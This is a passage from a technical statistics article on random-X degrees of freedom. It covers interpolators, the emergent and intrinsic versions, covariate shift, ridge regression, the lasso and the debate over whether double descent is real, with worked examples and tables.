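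They also studied interpolating splines, which are smooth curves that pass through every data point and are made of polynomial pieces. For 21 evenly spaced inputs, the count rose with the degree of the polynomials and exceeded n at degree nine.

To convert these values, let r be the predictive model degrees of freedom divided by n. The normalised optimism on pure noise is 2r, and the large-n formula gives a share of 1 + r − √(1 + r²). The results are:

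| Interpolator | Predictive model degrees of freedom | Intrinsic random-X degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between points | 0.833n | 0.53n |
| Curved weights (both schemes) | 0.863n and 0.867n | 0.54n |
| Cubic spline | 0.932n | 0.57n |
| Spline of degree 7 | 0.991n | 0.58n |
| One-nearest-neighbour | n | 0.59n |
| Spline of degree 9 | 1.056n | 0.60n |
| Spline of degree 11 | 1.618n | 0.72n |

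With only 21 observations, the large-n formula slightly overestimates the degrees of freedom. It gives 15.0 for the spline of degree 11, while the exact formula gives 14.4.

On the linear scale, this spline appears to have more parameters than there are observations. Its sum of squared weights averages 2.24, so its predictions at new inputs have more than twice the variance of a prediction that copies one training response. This is probably because high-degree curves can swing widely between data points. On the matched scale, the spline has the same optimism as a regression with fewer features than observations.

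Another of their examples averages all the responses within a fixed distance of the new input. Suppose the inputs are evenly spaced and the distance is just short of one spacing. At each training input, only that input's own response is within range, so the method interpolates. Almost everywhere else, it averages two responses. The method has 0.75n predictive model degrees of freedom, and its matched count is exactly 0.5n in large samples.

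### A floor for interpolators

The map from optimism to degrees of freedom also implies a floor for interpolators. This is a deduction from the formula and not one of Patil and colleagues' theorems. An interpolator has zero training error, so its optimism equals its whole prediction error. No predictor can have a random-X error below σ², so x is at least 1. Because the map is increasing, the degrees of freedom are at least about

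nω(1) = n(3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382n

With 100 observations, the exact floor is 37.9. All interpolators therefore lie between 37.9 and 99.

An interpolator's count can get close to the floor. If the interpolator averages k responses equally at almost every new input, its normalised optimism on pure noise is 1 + 1/k. This gives a count of 0.59n for k = 1, 0.50n for k = 2 and 0.40n for k = 20. The count approaches 0.382n, even on real responses, for the Nadaraya–Watson interpolators whose error at new inputs approaches σ².

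Degrees of freedom do not measure predictive accuracy. A procedure that returns the true function f whatever the data has zero degrees of freedom, while an ideal interpolator with the same prediction error, σ², has about 38 for every 100 observations. The interpolator has more because it reproduces the noise in the training responses, although this does not harm its predictions at new inputs.

The matched regression has the same gap between training error and random-X error as the interpolator, but its predictions are much worse. With 38 features and 100 observations, least squares has a training error of 0.62σ² and a random-X error of 1.62σ².

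### Would another reference family give the same count?

The reference data are partly arbitrary, since Patil and colleagues could have chosen other features, coefficients or noise, but some of these choices make no difference. The optimism of the reference regression doesn't depend on the covariance matrix of the Gaussian features, because the matrix cancels in the derivation. Mourtada gives a reason that applies to any input distribution. Least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of the features, such as replacing two of them with their sum and difference.

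The optimism of least squares doesn't depend on the true coefficients, because least squares is unbiased when the linear model is correct. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, as long as it has mean zero, the same variance for every observation and no correlation between observations. The optimism is proportional to the noise variance σ², so dividing by σ² removes that dependence.

The shape of the input distribution matters more, but in large samples Patil and colleagues' limit theorem gives the same optimism for Gaussian features and other linear mixtures of independent components. This is because the optimism depends on the inputs only through the eigenvalues of a random matrix, and a classical result shows that the relevant average of these eigenvalues approaches the same limit whatever the distribution of the components. Patil and colleagues conclude that the choice of Gaussian features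 is in a certain sense unimportant.

For a finite sample, however, the distribution of the features matters. Suppose the features are independent coin flips, coded +1 and −1. The theorem covers them, but there is a tiny chance that two features agree in every observation, in which case least squares has no unique solution. Because of that chance, the formula for the expected prediction error gives an infinite value, even with only two features. Mourtada notes that the expected error need not converge even when the error for typical data sets does. Gaussian features avoid the problem for every d below n − 1.

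Mourtada also questions whether the limit is universal, because it relies on the inputs having independent components. With many independent components, almost all inputs have nearly the same length, which need not be true of real data.

For example, suppose the features are Gaussian, but all of them are multiplied by 3 in a random half of the cases. The features are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. In a large sample with half as many features as observations, the leverages are close to 0.75 for the cases multiplied by 3 and 0.25 for the rest. Mourtada's formula σ²E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)], where ℓ is the leverage of a new case, then gives a prediction variance of 1.67σ², compared with σ² for Gaussian features. The normalised optimism is 2.17 instead of 1.5, so a correct regression with n/2 features has about 0.61n degrees of freedom.

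The degrees of freedom of a correct regression can exceed the number of features by much more than they can fall below it. With 100 observations and 50 features, Mourtada's lower bound on the variance implies at least 49.2 degrees of freedom, whatever the input distribution. Predicting the average training response everywhere reaches the bound exactly. This is least squares on a single feature that always equals 1, and on pure noise it has 0.90 degrees of freedom with ten observations and 0.99 with 100.

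So even for least squares, the random-X degrees of freedom need not equal the number of coefficients. They count equivalent Gaussian features, so with other features they can be higher than the number of coefficients or slightly lower.

### The reference model has no bias

The most important assumption is that the linear model is correct for the reference data. The optimism of the reference regression then comes only from variance, while the predictor under study may also have excess bias. Patil and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, so that the emergent version includes the effect of a wrong model.

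This effect can be large for the procedure that predicts the average response. Its random-X optimism was 0.010 in the earlier example with 1,000 houses, a noise variance of 1 and a variance of 4 between the true means. This corresponds to 5.0 degrees of freedom, although the procedure estimates only one number. With ten houses, the optimism is 1.0, which corresponds to 3.5 degrees of freedom. The ceiling rules out the unlimited counts that Janson and colleagues criticised, but a predictor can still have more degrees of freedom than coefficients.

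Omitted features have a similar effect. Luan, Lee and Zhu proved that if all the features are Gaussian and the true mean is linear, the features left out of a regression act exactly like extra noise. Suppose a regression uses ten features and 100 observations, and the part of the true mean that those features cannot predict has variance σ². The regression's optimism is then twice that of a ten-feature regression that omits no relevant features, so it has 18.9 degrees of freedom.

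A reference family with a wrong model would be hard to use, because its optimism would depend on how the model was wrong. Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, derived this dependence for large samples. If ℓ(x₀) is the best linear prediction at a new input x₀, and the features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, then for Gaussian features

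n × optimism/(2σ²) ≈ d + (1/σ²) E[(f(x₀) − ℓ(x₀))² × x₀ᵀΣ⁻¹x₀]

The second term is zero when the true mean is linear. Suppose instead that there is one standard normal feature, no intercept, a noise variance of 1 and a true mean equal to the square of the feature. The best linear prediction is then zero everywhere, and the second term is the feature's average sixth power, which is 15. This regression with one coefficient therefore has the same optimism as a correctly specified regression with 16. If we used misspecified regressions like this one as the reference family, we would have to choose a particular curve for the true mean at every d, and the resulting parameter counts would depend on those curves.

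Luo and Zhu use the left-hand side of the formula as their measure of complexity. Like the emergent version, it includes bias, but it keeps the linear scale and so has no upper limit.

### Negative optimism

A predictor with negative random-X optimism has no match, because the reference regressions all have an optimism of zero or more. The classical count can be negative, because its straight-line relation between optimism and degrees of freedom extends below zero. For example, predicting minus the observed response at every training input gives −n degrees of freedom.

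This problem doesn't arise for most standard methods. Luo and Zhu prove that if a procedure minimises training error over a fixed class of functions, its expected random-X optimism is never negative. The two-sample argument that ruled out negative excess bias extends this result to procedures that minimise training error plus a penalty whose form and strength are fixed in advance. Here both samples contain noisy responses instead of true means. The penalties again cancel on average, so the expected training error is no higher than the random-X error.

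This argument shows that the optimism cannot be negative for ridge regression or the lasso with a fixed penalty, although Luo and Zhu write that regularisation can make it negative. The argument does not cover a penalty that the analyst chooses after looking at the responses.

Negative optimism can occur when a procedure treats the training inputs differently from new ones. Random forests do this if an analyst uses out-of-bag predictions as the fitted values. A simpler example is a procedure that predicts the average of all ten training responses at a new input, but the average of the other nine at each training input. On pure noise, the training error is σ²(1 + 1/9) and the random-X error is σ²(1 + 1/10), so the optimism is −0.011σ². The formula for d then gives −0.05, but a regression can't have a negative number of features.

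## Separating the fitting of noise from bias and shifted data

In the earlier example, a procedure that predicts the average of 1,000 training prices for every house had 5.0 random-X degrees of freedom, although it estimates only one number. One of the five comes from noise in the training prices, and the other four come from bias, because the average leaves out real differences between houses. Patil and colleagues separate the two contributions by training the same procedure twice, once on the real responses and once on pure noise.

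### The emergent and intrinsic versions

For the emergent version, the analyst trains the procedure on the real responses and divides its random-X optimism by σ². For the intrinsic version, she keeps the training inputs but replaces the responses with independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². She trains the procedure on these draws, tests it on fresh noise at new inputs, and again divides the optimism by σ². She converts both results into degrees of freedom by matching them to least squares, as before.

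The emergent version of degrees of freedom is the number of features with which least squares would have as large a gap between training error and error at new inputs as the procedure has on a given problem. The intrinsic version measures how strongly the procedure fits responses that are unrelated to the inputs.

Both versions can use the same reference family because the optimism of the reference regression comes only from variance and is the same on pure noise as on real responses. The intrinsic version therefore compares the given predictor's variance with that of the reference regression. In the emergent version, any excess bias in the given predictor increases the number of features in the matching regression.

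### Formulas for linear smoothers

For a linear smoother, both versions have closed formulas. With H for the hat matrix and h₀ for the list of weights at a new input x₀, the normalised optimism on pure noise is

intrinsic x = E[ (2/n) trace(H) + ‖h₀‖² − (1/n) trace(HᵀH) ]

The first term is the fixed-X optimism and the other two are the excess variance, all in units of σ². Neither the true mean f nor the noise variance appears in the formula, so an analyst who knows the distribution of the inputs could calculate the intrinsic degrees of freedom before collecting any responses.

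On real responses, the excess bias comes on top:

emergent x = intrinsic x + (excess bias)/σ²

excess bias = E[(f(x₀) − h₀ᵀf(X))²] − (1/n) E‖f(X) − Hf(X)‖²

where f(X) is the list of true means at the training inputs. The two parts simply add up because the weights do not depend on the responses, so the variance is the same for every f. For the same reason, the real noise need not be normal.

The k-nearest-neighbour method is an easy case. It has n/k classical degrees of freedom, so the first term is 2/k, and its excess variance is zero. This gives

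intrinsic x = 2/k

In large samples this corresponds to n(1 + 1/k − √(1 + 1/k²)) degrees of freedom. One neighbour gives 0.586n and ten neighbours give 0.095n, compared with classical values of n and 0.1n.

The emergent version also depends on how alike the neighbours are. If the data are so dense that neighbours have almost the same true mean, the excess bias is negligible and the two versions agree. At the other extreme, suppose that the neighbours' true means are no closer to the target's than those of houses picked at random. This is roughly what happens with very many features, because even the nearest house is then far away. If the true means have variance τ², the squared bias averages τ²(1 + 1/k) at a new input and τ²(1 − 1/k) at a training input, which is one of its own neighbours. The excess bias is 2τ²/k, so

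emergent x = (2/k)(1 + τ²/σ²)

With k = n this is the procedure that predicts the average price everywhere. The values for τ² = 4σ² are:

| Neighbours | Classical | Intrinsic | Emergent, unrelated neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | 0.586n | 0.901n |
| 2 | 0.5n | 0.382n | 0.807n |
| 10 | 0.1n | 0.095n | 0.382n |
| 50 | 0.02n | 0.020n | 0.095n |

Patil and colleagues simulated nearest neighbours with 300 features and either 200 or 500 observations. The intrinsic degrees of freedom were slightly below the classical ones and always below the emergent ones. For small k, the emergent values were also above the classical ones, except that this can't hold at k = 1, where the classical value is n and the emergent value is at most n − 1.

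### A linear fit to a curved truth

Any true mean f splits into its best linear approximation and a remainder that no linear model can represent. Write σ²_NL for the variance of the remainder. In large samples, Patil and colleagues prove that for least squares with d features, the remainder acts like extra noise:

emergent x = (d/n + d/(n − d)) × (1 + σ²_NL/σ²)

They assume that the features are linear mixtures of independent components, as in their earlier limit theorem.

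Suppose that there are half as many features as observations and that the remainder has the same variance as the noise. The training error is then σ² and the random-X error is 4σ², where a correct model would have 0.5σ² and 2σ². The normalised optimism is 3 instead of 1.5, which corresponds to 0.70n degrees of freedom. The intrinsic version gives 0.50n, the actual number of features. Here are the emergent values for other cases:

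| Features | No remainder | σ²_NL = σ² | σ²_NL = 4σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.10n | 0.19n | 0.40n |
| 0.5n | 0.50n | 0.70n | 0.87n |
| 0.9n | 0.90n | 0.95n | 0.98n |

The first value in each row is also the intrinsic degrees of freedom for every case in that row. Bias adds far more to the prediction error in the bottom row than in the top row, but it adds few degrees of freedom there because the count is already close to its upper limit.

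### How optimism depends on the true function

Luo and Zhu study the same dependence when the number of features stays fixed and the number of observations grows. They start from an exact formula for a given set of training inputs, with one part that depends on the true mean and one that does not. Luan, Lee and Zhu derived the same split in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* but used only the part that does not depend on the true mean to measure complexity, while Luo and Zhu use both. With many observations the linear and matched scales agree, so Luo and Zhu's large-sample formula from the previous section also gives the emergent degrees of freedom. For Gaussian features, its first term is d, which the predictive model degrees of freedom also approach as n grows. The second term is the squared difference between the true mean and the best linear prediction, weighted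 by x₀ᵀΣ⁻¹x₀, averaged over new inputs and divided by σ².

One of their examples fits a line through the origin to a function that is zero for negative x and equal to x for positive x, with a standard normal input. The best line has slope ½ and leaves an error of |x|/2. The second term is 0.75/σ², so this fit with one coefficient has 1.75 degrees of freedom when the noise variance σ² is 1, 8.5 when it is 0.1 and 76 when it is 0.01. More observations do not lower these values, because the excess bias and the variance both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

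Another example is a cubic, f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³, again fitted by a line through the origin. The second term is then

(a₀² + 6a₀a₂ + 15a₂² + 42a₃²)/σ²

The slope a₁ does not appear, because the line fits that part of the function exactly. Luo and Zhu show that this holds for other power series. With a noise variance of 1, the function 1,000x gives one degree of freedom and x³ gives 43.

These figures are higher than Patil and colleagues' formula would give. For the function with the kink, the remainder |x|/2 has a mean square of 0.25, so if it acted like plain noise it would add 0.25/σ², a third of the actual amount. The actual amount is larger because the factor x₀ᵀΣ⁻¹x₀ is large for inputs far from the centre, which have the most influence on a least squares fit, and |x|/2 is also largest there. With hundreds of Gaussian features, the factor is close to d at almost every input,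 so the remainder does act like noise.

### When bias must add degrees of freedom

For a linear smoother, the emergent degrees of freedom exceed the intrinsic ones exactly when the excess bias is positive. Rosset and Tibshirani's two-sample argument shows that the excess bias cannot be negative for linear smoothers that minimise squared error plus a fixed penalty. Patil and colleagues list the methods this covers: least squares, ridgeless regression, ridge regression and its kernel version, smoothing splines, and thin-plate splines, which are smoothing splines for several inputs. The argument does not cover nearest neighbours, which do not minimise such a criterion, so the only evidence for them comes from simulations.

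The lasso is harder because its weights depend on the responses. Its variance on pure noise can differ from its variance on real data, and the difference between the two versions is no longer just excess bias. Patil and colleagues assume independent Gaussian features and a linear true mean, and prove that the emergent version is at least as large as the other in the limit where observations and features grow in proportion. They have no such result for finite samples.

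They also write that the emergent version is generally larger. Some procedures that search are exceptions. Suppose best subset regression selects ten of 100 independent Gaussian features, using 10,000 observations. On pure noise, it selects the ten features that happen to correlate most strongly with the noise, which gives about 43 degrees of freedom. If exactly ten features have strong linear effects, it selects those ten every time and has about 10 degrees of freedom. The intrinsic version is larger here because it includes the effect of a search that the real data make unnecessary.

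### Should complexity depend on the truth?

Janson and colleagues objected that a parameter count should not depend on the unknown true means. This objection is stronger against the emergent version than against the classical count, because the classical count of a linear smoother depends only on the inputs. Under the emergent version, two estate agents who fit the same regression to the same houses, one to predict prices and the other to predict days on the market, would report different complexities.

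The emergent version can also be high for very rigid procedures. In the earlier example of predicting with the average price of ten houses, if the variance between the true means stays at 4 but the noise variance falls to 0.01, the normalised optimism rises to 80.2. This gives 8.9 degrees of freedom out of a possible 9. It would be strange to call this procedure almost maximally complex, since it predicts the same price for every house.

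The emergent version can also fall when the model grows. The earlier regression with ten features and 100 observations had 18.9 degrees of freedom because it omitted relevant features. If five more features account for everything it missed, adding them lowers the figure to 15. In the example with the kink and a noise variance of 0.1, adding an intercept to the line lowers the degrees of freedom from 8.5 to 5.6.

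The distinction between bias and noise is also partly a matter of definition. Suppose the agent with the ten-feature regression never recorded the other features. If all the features are Gaussian and the true mean is linear in them, the part of the price that her ten features can't predict then counts as noise. The noise variance becomes 2σ² instead of σ², and the same regression on the same data has 10 emergent degrees of freedom. The emergent degrees of freedom therefore depend on which inputs the analyst counts as available, even if the procedure never uses them.

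The argument for including bias is that it contributes to the gap between training error and prediction error. In the regression with n/2 features and a remainder as large as the noise, the training error is σ². Adding the intrinsic optimism of 1.5σ² gives an estimated prediction error of 2.5σ², but the actual prediction error is 4σ². An analyst who wants to know how much the training error understates the prediction error on a particular problem needs the emergent optimism, which includes bias.

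Pure noise can also be an unrepresentative test, as best subset regression shows. The error can go the other way for a lasso whose penalty is selected by cross-validation. On pure noise, cross-validation will usually select a very large penalty, so the lasso will predict almost the same value everywhere. Its intrinsic degrees of freedom would then be low, even if it uses many features on real data.

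For linear smoothers, the intrinsic version is the better measure of complexity in the ordinary sense, because it depends only on the smoother and the inputs. The emergent version is more a measure of how poor a guide training error is to test error on a given problem. For procedures that adapt to the data, neither version isolates complexity, and both are worth calculating.

### Adding covariate shift

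So far the new inputs have come from the same distribution as the training inputs. In practice the distributions often differ, for example when an agent trains a model in one town and uses it in another. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the relationship between inputs and responses stays the same. Patil and colleagues extend their approach to attribute some of the degrees of freedom to the shift.

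They calculate four values with the same reference family, training on either real responses or pure noise and drawing the test inputs from either the original distribution or the shifted one. The values are D(noise, same), D(real, same), D(noise, shifted) and D(real, shifted), where "same" means the original distribution. D(noise, same) is the intrinsic version, and D(real, shifted) is the total to explain.

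The difficulty is that the contribution of bias depends on whether the analyst adds it before or after the shift. The map from optimism to degrees of freedom flattens out, so whatever comes later adds less. Patil and colleagues adapt a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a group's winnings by averaging what each member adds over all the orders in which they could join. With two sources there are two orders, so

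bias part = ½[D(real, same) − D(noise, same)] + ½[D(real, shifted) − D(noise, shifted)]

shift part = ½[D(noise, shifted) − D(noise, same)] + ½[D(real, shifted) − D(real, same)]

These two parts and the intrinsic version add up to the total.

For example, take a regression on n/2 Gaussian features that omits other, independent features, which contribute a variance of σ² to the true mean. At the test inputs, the spread of the features in the regression doubles, and the omitted features stay as they were. The four values are:

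| | Same inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.50n | 0.79n |
| Real responses | 0.70n | 0.89n |

Bias adds 0.20n without the shift and 0.10n with it, so its share is the average, 0.15n. The shift's share is 0.24n, and variance accounts for the remaining 0.50n.

Variance is left out of the averaging because it always comes first, where the map is steepest. Without the shift, bias and variance each contribute 1.5σ² to the optimism in this example, but variance is assigned 0.50n degrees of freedom and bias 0.20n. The size of a part is therefore a poor guide to its share of the prediction error.

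Patil and colleagues applied the split to simulated data with 200 observations, 100 features and a linear true mean. They moved and rescaled the distribution of the test features, and compared ridge regression, nearest neighbours and random forests, each tuned to minimise its error on the shifted data. Nearest neighbours had the smallest intrinsic part, ridge regression the smallest bias part and random forests the smallest shift part.

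The result for ridge regression is unsurprising, because the true function was linear. The result for forests also makes sense, because their predictions are averages of training responses and so can't become extreme at distant inputs as a linear model's can. But nearest neighbours also average training responses. Their variance is σ²/k at any input, so the shift adds nothing on pure noise, and their whole shift part must come from the interaction between shift and bias.

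Part of the ranking may reflect the degrees-of-freedom scale. If the shift raises the normalised optimism by 1, the degrees of freedom rise by 0.28n for a predictor whose optimism starts at 0.5, but by only 0.07n for one that starts at 3. A predictor with low intrinsic degrees of freedom can therefore have a large shift part even if the shift raises its optimism no more than it does for other predictors. The tuning also used the error on shifted data, which an analyst would rarely have in advance.

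## Results for ridge regression, the lasso and random forests

For ridge regression and the lasso, Patil and colleagues derive formulas for the limits of the classical, intrinsic and emergent degrees of freedom as the number of features p and the number of observations n grow in proportion. For random forests, they rely on simulation.

### Ridge regression and its induced penalty

Ridge regression here uses the average squared error instead of the sum, so λ = 1 corresponds to a penalty of n in the earlier examples. All three limits involve a second number, the induced penalty μ, which solves

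μ = λ + (μ/n) Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + μ)

The numbers s₁, …, sₚ are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. They measure how much the features vary in the population along p perpendicular directions.

The sum has the same form as the classical degrees of freedom of ridge regression, with population variances instead of sample variances and μ instead of λ. In large samples it agrees with the classical degrees of freedom. If a regression has 0.3n classical degrees of freedom, the equation becomes μ = λ + 0.3μ, so μ is about 1.43 times the chosen penalty λ. The extra shrinkage occurs because a sample that is small relative to p does not fully determine the coefficients in every direction, and the undetermined part shrinks towards zero. When n is much larger than p, μ is close to λ.

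The other two ingredients are

V = (1/n) Σⱼ (sⱼ/(sⱼ + μ))²

B = (1/σ²) Σⱼ sⱼ (μbⱼ/(sⱼ + μ))²

where bⱼ is the true coefficient along direction j. V measures how strongly the fit follows noise, and B is the squared bias caused by shrinkage, in units of the noise variance. After a little algebra, the limits that Patil and colleagues prove are

classical ≈ n(1 − λ/μ)

intrinsic ≈ nω((1 − λ²/μ²)/(1 − V))

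emergent ≈ nω((1 − λ²/μ²)(1 + B + σ²_NL/σ²)/(1 − V))

Here ω is the large-sample map from normalised optimism to degrees of freedom, and σ²_NL is the variance of the part of the true mean that no linear model can represent. The fraction (1 + B + σ²_NL/σ²)/(1 − V) is the random-X error in units of σ². The training error is λ²/μ² times this error, so multiplying the random-X error by 1 − λ²/μ² gives the optimism.

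For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the equation for μ is a quadratic. The following values are for twice as many features as observations and a linear true mean with variance 4σ²:

| Penalty λ | Induced penalty μ | Classical | Intrinsic | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | n | 0.59n | 0.76n |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.92n | 0.54n | 0.75n |
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.59n | 0.38n | 0.70n |
| 5 | 6.74 | 0.26n | 0.21n | 0.57n |

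The limits are accurate at moderate sample sizes. Patil and colleagues simulated data with 300 correlated features and either 200 or 500 observations. The averages over 100 data sets closely followed the theoretical curves.

For any sample size, the intrinsic degrees of freedom of ridge regression always fall toward zero as the penalty grows. Ridge regression has no bias on pure noise, so a larger penalty lowers the error at new inputs by lowering the variance. It also raises the training error, which further narrows the gap between the two errors.

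As the penalty λ increases, the emergent degrees of freedom can rise before they fall, because shrinkage adds bias. Suppose n/10 uncorrelated features account for a variance of 25σ² in the true mean. At λ = 0, 2 and 5, the emergent degrees of freedom are 0.10n, 0.32n and 0.26n, while the intrinsic degrees of freedom are 0.10n, 0.03n and 0.02n. Over-shrinking a strong signal makes the fit less sensitive to noise but widens the gap between training error and prediction error.

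### Double descent when the penalty vanishes

As λ goes to zero, ridge regression becomes ridgeless regression. With fewer features than observations, μ goes to zero too, and the intrinsic degrees of freedom are simply p. With more features than observations, μ stays positive, because the equation becomes

Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + μ) = n

For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the solution is μ = p/n − 1. With three times as many features as observations, the smallest-norm solution therefore behaves as if it had a penalty of 2, although the analyst set none. V is n/p, so the normalised optimism on pure noise is

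intrinsic x = p/(p − n)

The training error is zero, so this is also the whole random-X error on pure noise, in units of σ². With a linear true mean of variance 4σ², spread evenly over all the features, the degrees of freedom are:

| Features | Classical | Intrinsic | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5n | 0.5n | 0.50n | 0.50n |
| 1.5n | n | 0.70n | 0.78n |
| 2n | n | 0.59n | 0.76n |
| 3n | n | 0.50n | 0.77n |
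| 10n | n | 0.41n | 0.80n |
| Limit | n | 0.38n | 0.81n |

The intrinsic degrees of freedom approach 0.382n, the lower bound for interpolators. Patil and colleagues prove that the limiting intrinsic degrees of freedom rise until p = n and fall afterwards, including when the features are correlated.

The peak in double descent comes from the variance at new inputs, which for uncorrelated features is σ²p/(n − p) before the peak and σ²n/(p − n) after it. The first formula is the large-sample version of the one derived earlier for least squares.

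The second formula shrinks because observations with many features are almost perpendicular to one another. With 100 observations of 10,000 independent features, each observation's list of features has a squared length of about 10,000, but the dot product of two different lists is typically about 100 in size. In the smallest-norm solution's prediction at a new input, the weight on each training response is roughly the dot product of the new input and that training input divided by 10,000, or about 0.01 in size. The squares of 100 such weights add up to about 0.01, so the variance is about 0.01σ². At a training input, the weight on that input's own response is exactly 1, so the fit reproduces the noise in the training data, even though almost none of that noise affects predictions at new inputs.

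It passes on little of the signal either. In the table, the random-X error beyond p = n is lowest at p = 2n, where it is 4σ², and then rises towards 5σ², the error of predicting zero everywhere. The emergent degrees of freedom follow the same pattern. A longer second descent requires something more, such as extra features that carry new information. Patil and colleagues' example, with 100 observations and up to 300 features, includes such features. They add the features in order of the size of their true coefficients, so models with fewer features leave out part of the signal.

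At p = n, the ridgeless error on pure noise is infinite, but a ridge penalty of λ = 1 reduces it to 1.17σ² and the intrinsic degrees of freedom to 0.30n. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly notes that double descent is no longer expected with practices such as early stopping, which stops training before the fit is complete.

### Replotting the error

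Patil and colleagues replot the prediction errors from their example with random-X degrees of freedom on the horizontal axis instead of the number of features, p. Every model with more features than observations then has the same horizontal position as a least squares regression with fewer features than observations. The most accurate model has more than 100 features, but its random-X degrees of freedom are relatively low.

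Two models at the same position on the new axis have the same optimism but can differ in accuracy. With 100 observations of pure noise, least squares on 50 uncorrelated features has a training error of 0.50σ² and a random-X error of 2.02σ². Ridgeless regression on 300 features has errors of 0 and 1.50σ². Both have about 50 intrinsic degrees of freedom, but the larger model predicts better. The replotted curve for pure noise therefore moves right as p rises to 100, then doubles back along a lower branch as p rises further.

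### Two kinds of parameter on one axis

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent in trees, boosting and linear regression comes from plotting two kinds of parameter on one axis. They reanalysed experiments that Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal had used to popularise the phenomenon in 2019.

In the tree experiment, the simplest case, the horizontal axis first shows the number of leaves in a single tree. A tree can't keep growing once its leaves are pure, so the axis then shows the number of trees. Test error rises towards the end of the first stage and falls in the second. When Curth and colleagues varied the leaves and the trees separately, they found no double descent in either case.

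Boosting fits small trees one after another, each to the errors left by the previous ones. In their boosting experiment, Belkin and colleagues similarly switched from adding boosting rounds to averaging more independently boosted models once the training error was almost zero. With the number of models fixed, test error followed a U- or L-shaped curve as the number of rounds grew. Averaging more models with the number of rounds fixed lowered the test error until it levelled off.

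The experiment used random Fourier features, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of an image's pixels. Curth and colleagues separate two roles that these features play in linear regression. Up to n features, each one adds a coefficient to fit. Beyond that, the smallest-norm solution still fits only n coefficients, and further features only improve the n combinations of features that those coefficients multiply. Curth and colleagues controlled the two roles separately with principal component regression, which fits least squares to the combinations that vary most. Test error was U-shaped in the number of combinations, and it fell steadily as excess features improved them.

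The most convincing evidence is that Curth and colleagues could shift or remove the peak in all three experiments by changing when they stopped adding the first kind of parameter and started adding the second. A second descent appeared even in models that never reached zero training error, so interpolation can't be the cause. They also produced several peaks in the regression experiment by switching back and forth between the two kinds of parameter.

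*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) repeats the two-stage tree experiment on 10,000 digit images, measuring error by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The error peaked near the interpolation point and fell sharply once more trees were added. The peak was more pronounced when all the training labels were random. Random labels leave nothing to learn, so the drop must come from weaker fitting of noise.

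Curth and colleagues then replace the parameter count with their effective parameters, which are n times the average sum of squared weights at either the training inputs or new ones. For k-nearest neighbours, the result is n/k in both cases. For ridgeless regression with p uncorrelated features, it remains n at the training inputs but is n²/(p − n) at new ones, which is 2n when p = 1.5n, 0.5n when p = 3n and 0.11n when p = 10n.

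In all three experiments, the number of effective parameters at the test inputs never rose after the switch, so plotting test error against it gave a U shape instead of double descent. Curth and colleagues note that Rademacher complexity could not have produced this shape for forests, because an earlier study found that it is no lower for a forest than for its individual trees.

### Does replotting explain the second descent?

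Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that both of the new counts are tied to prediction error, so that plotting error against them can never show double descent. They prove that for a linear smoother trained and tested on pure noise,

expected random-X error = σ²(1 + effective parameters/n)

where the effective parameters are those of Curth and colleagues at the new inputs. On pure noise, a plot of error against this count is a straight line whatever the method.

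The objection is fully justified for the emergent degrees of freedom of interpolators. Their optimism is their whole prediction error, so their emergent degrees of freedom are that error on another scale. An interpolator with 0.5n emergent degrees of freedom has an error of 1.5σ², and one with 0.8n has an error of 4.8σ². It would be circular to say that the second predicts worse because it is more complex.

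The objection is weaker for the effective parameters and the intrinsic degrees of freedom, because neither uses the test responses. They measure the variance part of the error, and the bias could rise as they fall. In the earlier table, going from 2n to 10n features lowers the intrinsic degrees of freedom from 0.59n to 0.41n but raises the error from 4σ² to 4.71σ². Variance does account for most of the second descent in the digit experiments, but this is an empirical finding. Curth and colleagues also compared boosted models that all fit the training data almost perfectly but differed in tree size and learning rate. Those with fewer effective parameters at the test inputs tended to have lower test error.

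Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that avoids the circularity. It equals 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two randomly drawn inputs, so it is high when these vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular. With this measure on the horizontal axis, the second descent remained for random Fourier features and random forests but disappeared for gradient boosting.

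For p uncorrelated Gaussian features, Allerbo and Schön's measure is 1 − 1/p, which always rises with p. Replacing p with such a measure only changes the spacing along the horizontal axis, so it can't remove a second descent. Whether the curve has one or two descents therefore depends on whether the chosen measure rises or falls beyond the interpolation point, and researchers can reasonably want either kind. Allerbo and Schön measure what a set of features could express, while the other counts measure how a fitted predictor responds to noise.

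Adding trees or excess features spreads each prediction over more training responses, which lowers the count. This mechanism explains the second descent, whereas replotting by itself only redescribes it. For trees and boosting, the two-axis argument also explains where the peak occurs, because the peak moves when the analyst switches axes at a different point. The argument is less complete for ordinary ridgeless regression, where the analyst never chooses to switch and the change at p = n follows from the algebra. The two-axis argument alone also doesn't explain why excess features help, but Curth and colleagues' measurements do. As they added random features, the combinations that had varied least in the training data came to vary much more, which made the coefficients on those combinations less sensitive to noise.

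### The lasso

The lasso's limits have the same structure as those of ridge regression, but the analyst has to solve for the induced penalty and the prediction error together. Patil and colleagues assume a linear true mean and independent Gaussian features with variance 1/n. They halve the sum of squared errors in the lasso's objective, so their λ is half the earlier one. Let b be a randomly chosen true coefficient, H a standard normal variable, and soft(u; t) the result of soft thresholding u at t. Then

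τ² = σ² + (p/n) E[(soft(b + τH; μ) − b)²]

μ = λ + (p/n) μ P(|b + τH| > μ)

In these equations, the lasso acts as if it observed each true coefficient separately with noise of variance τ² and applied soft thresholding at μ. The variance τ² exceeds σ² because errors in all the other coefficients act like extra noise, and it equals the random-X error. The probability in the second equation is the share of coefficients that are nonzero. The limits are

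classical ≈ n(1 − λ/μ)

emergent ≈ nω((1 − λ²/μ²)τ²/σ²)

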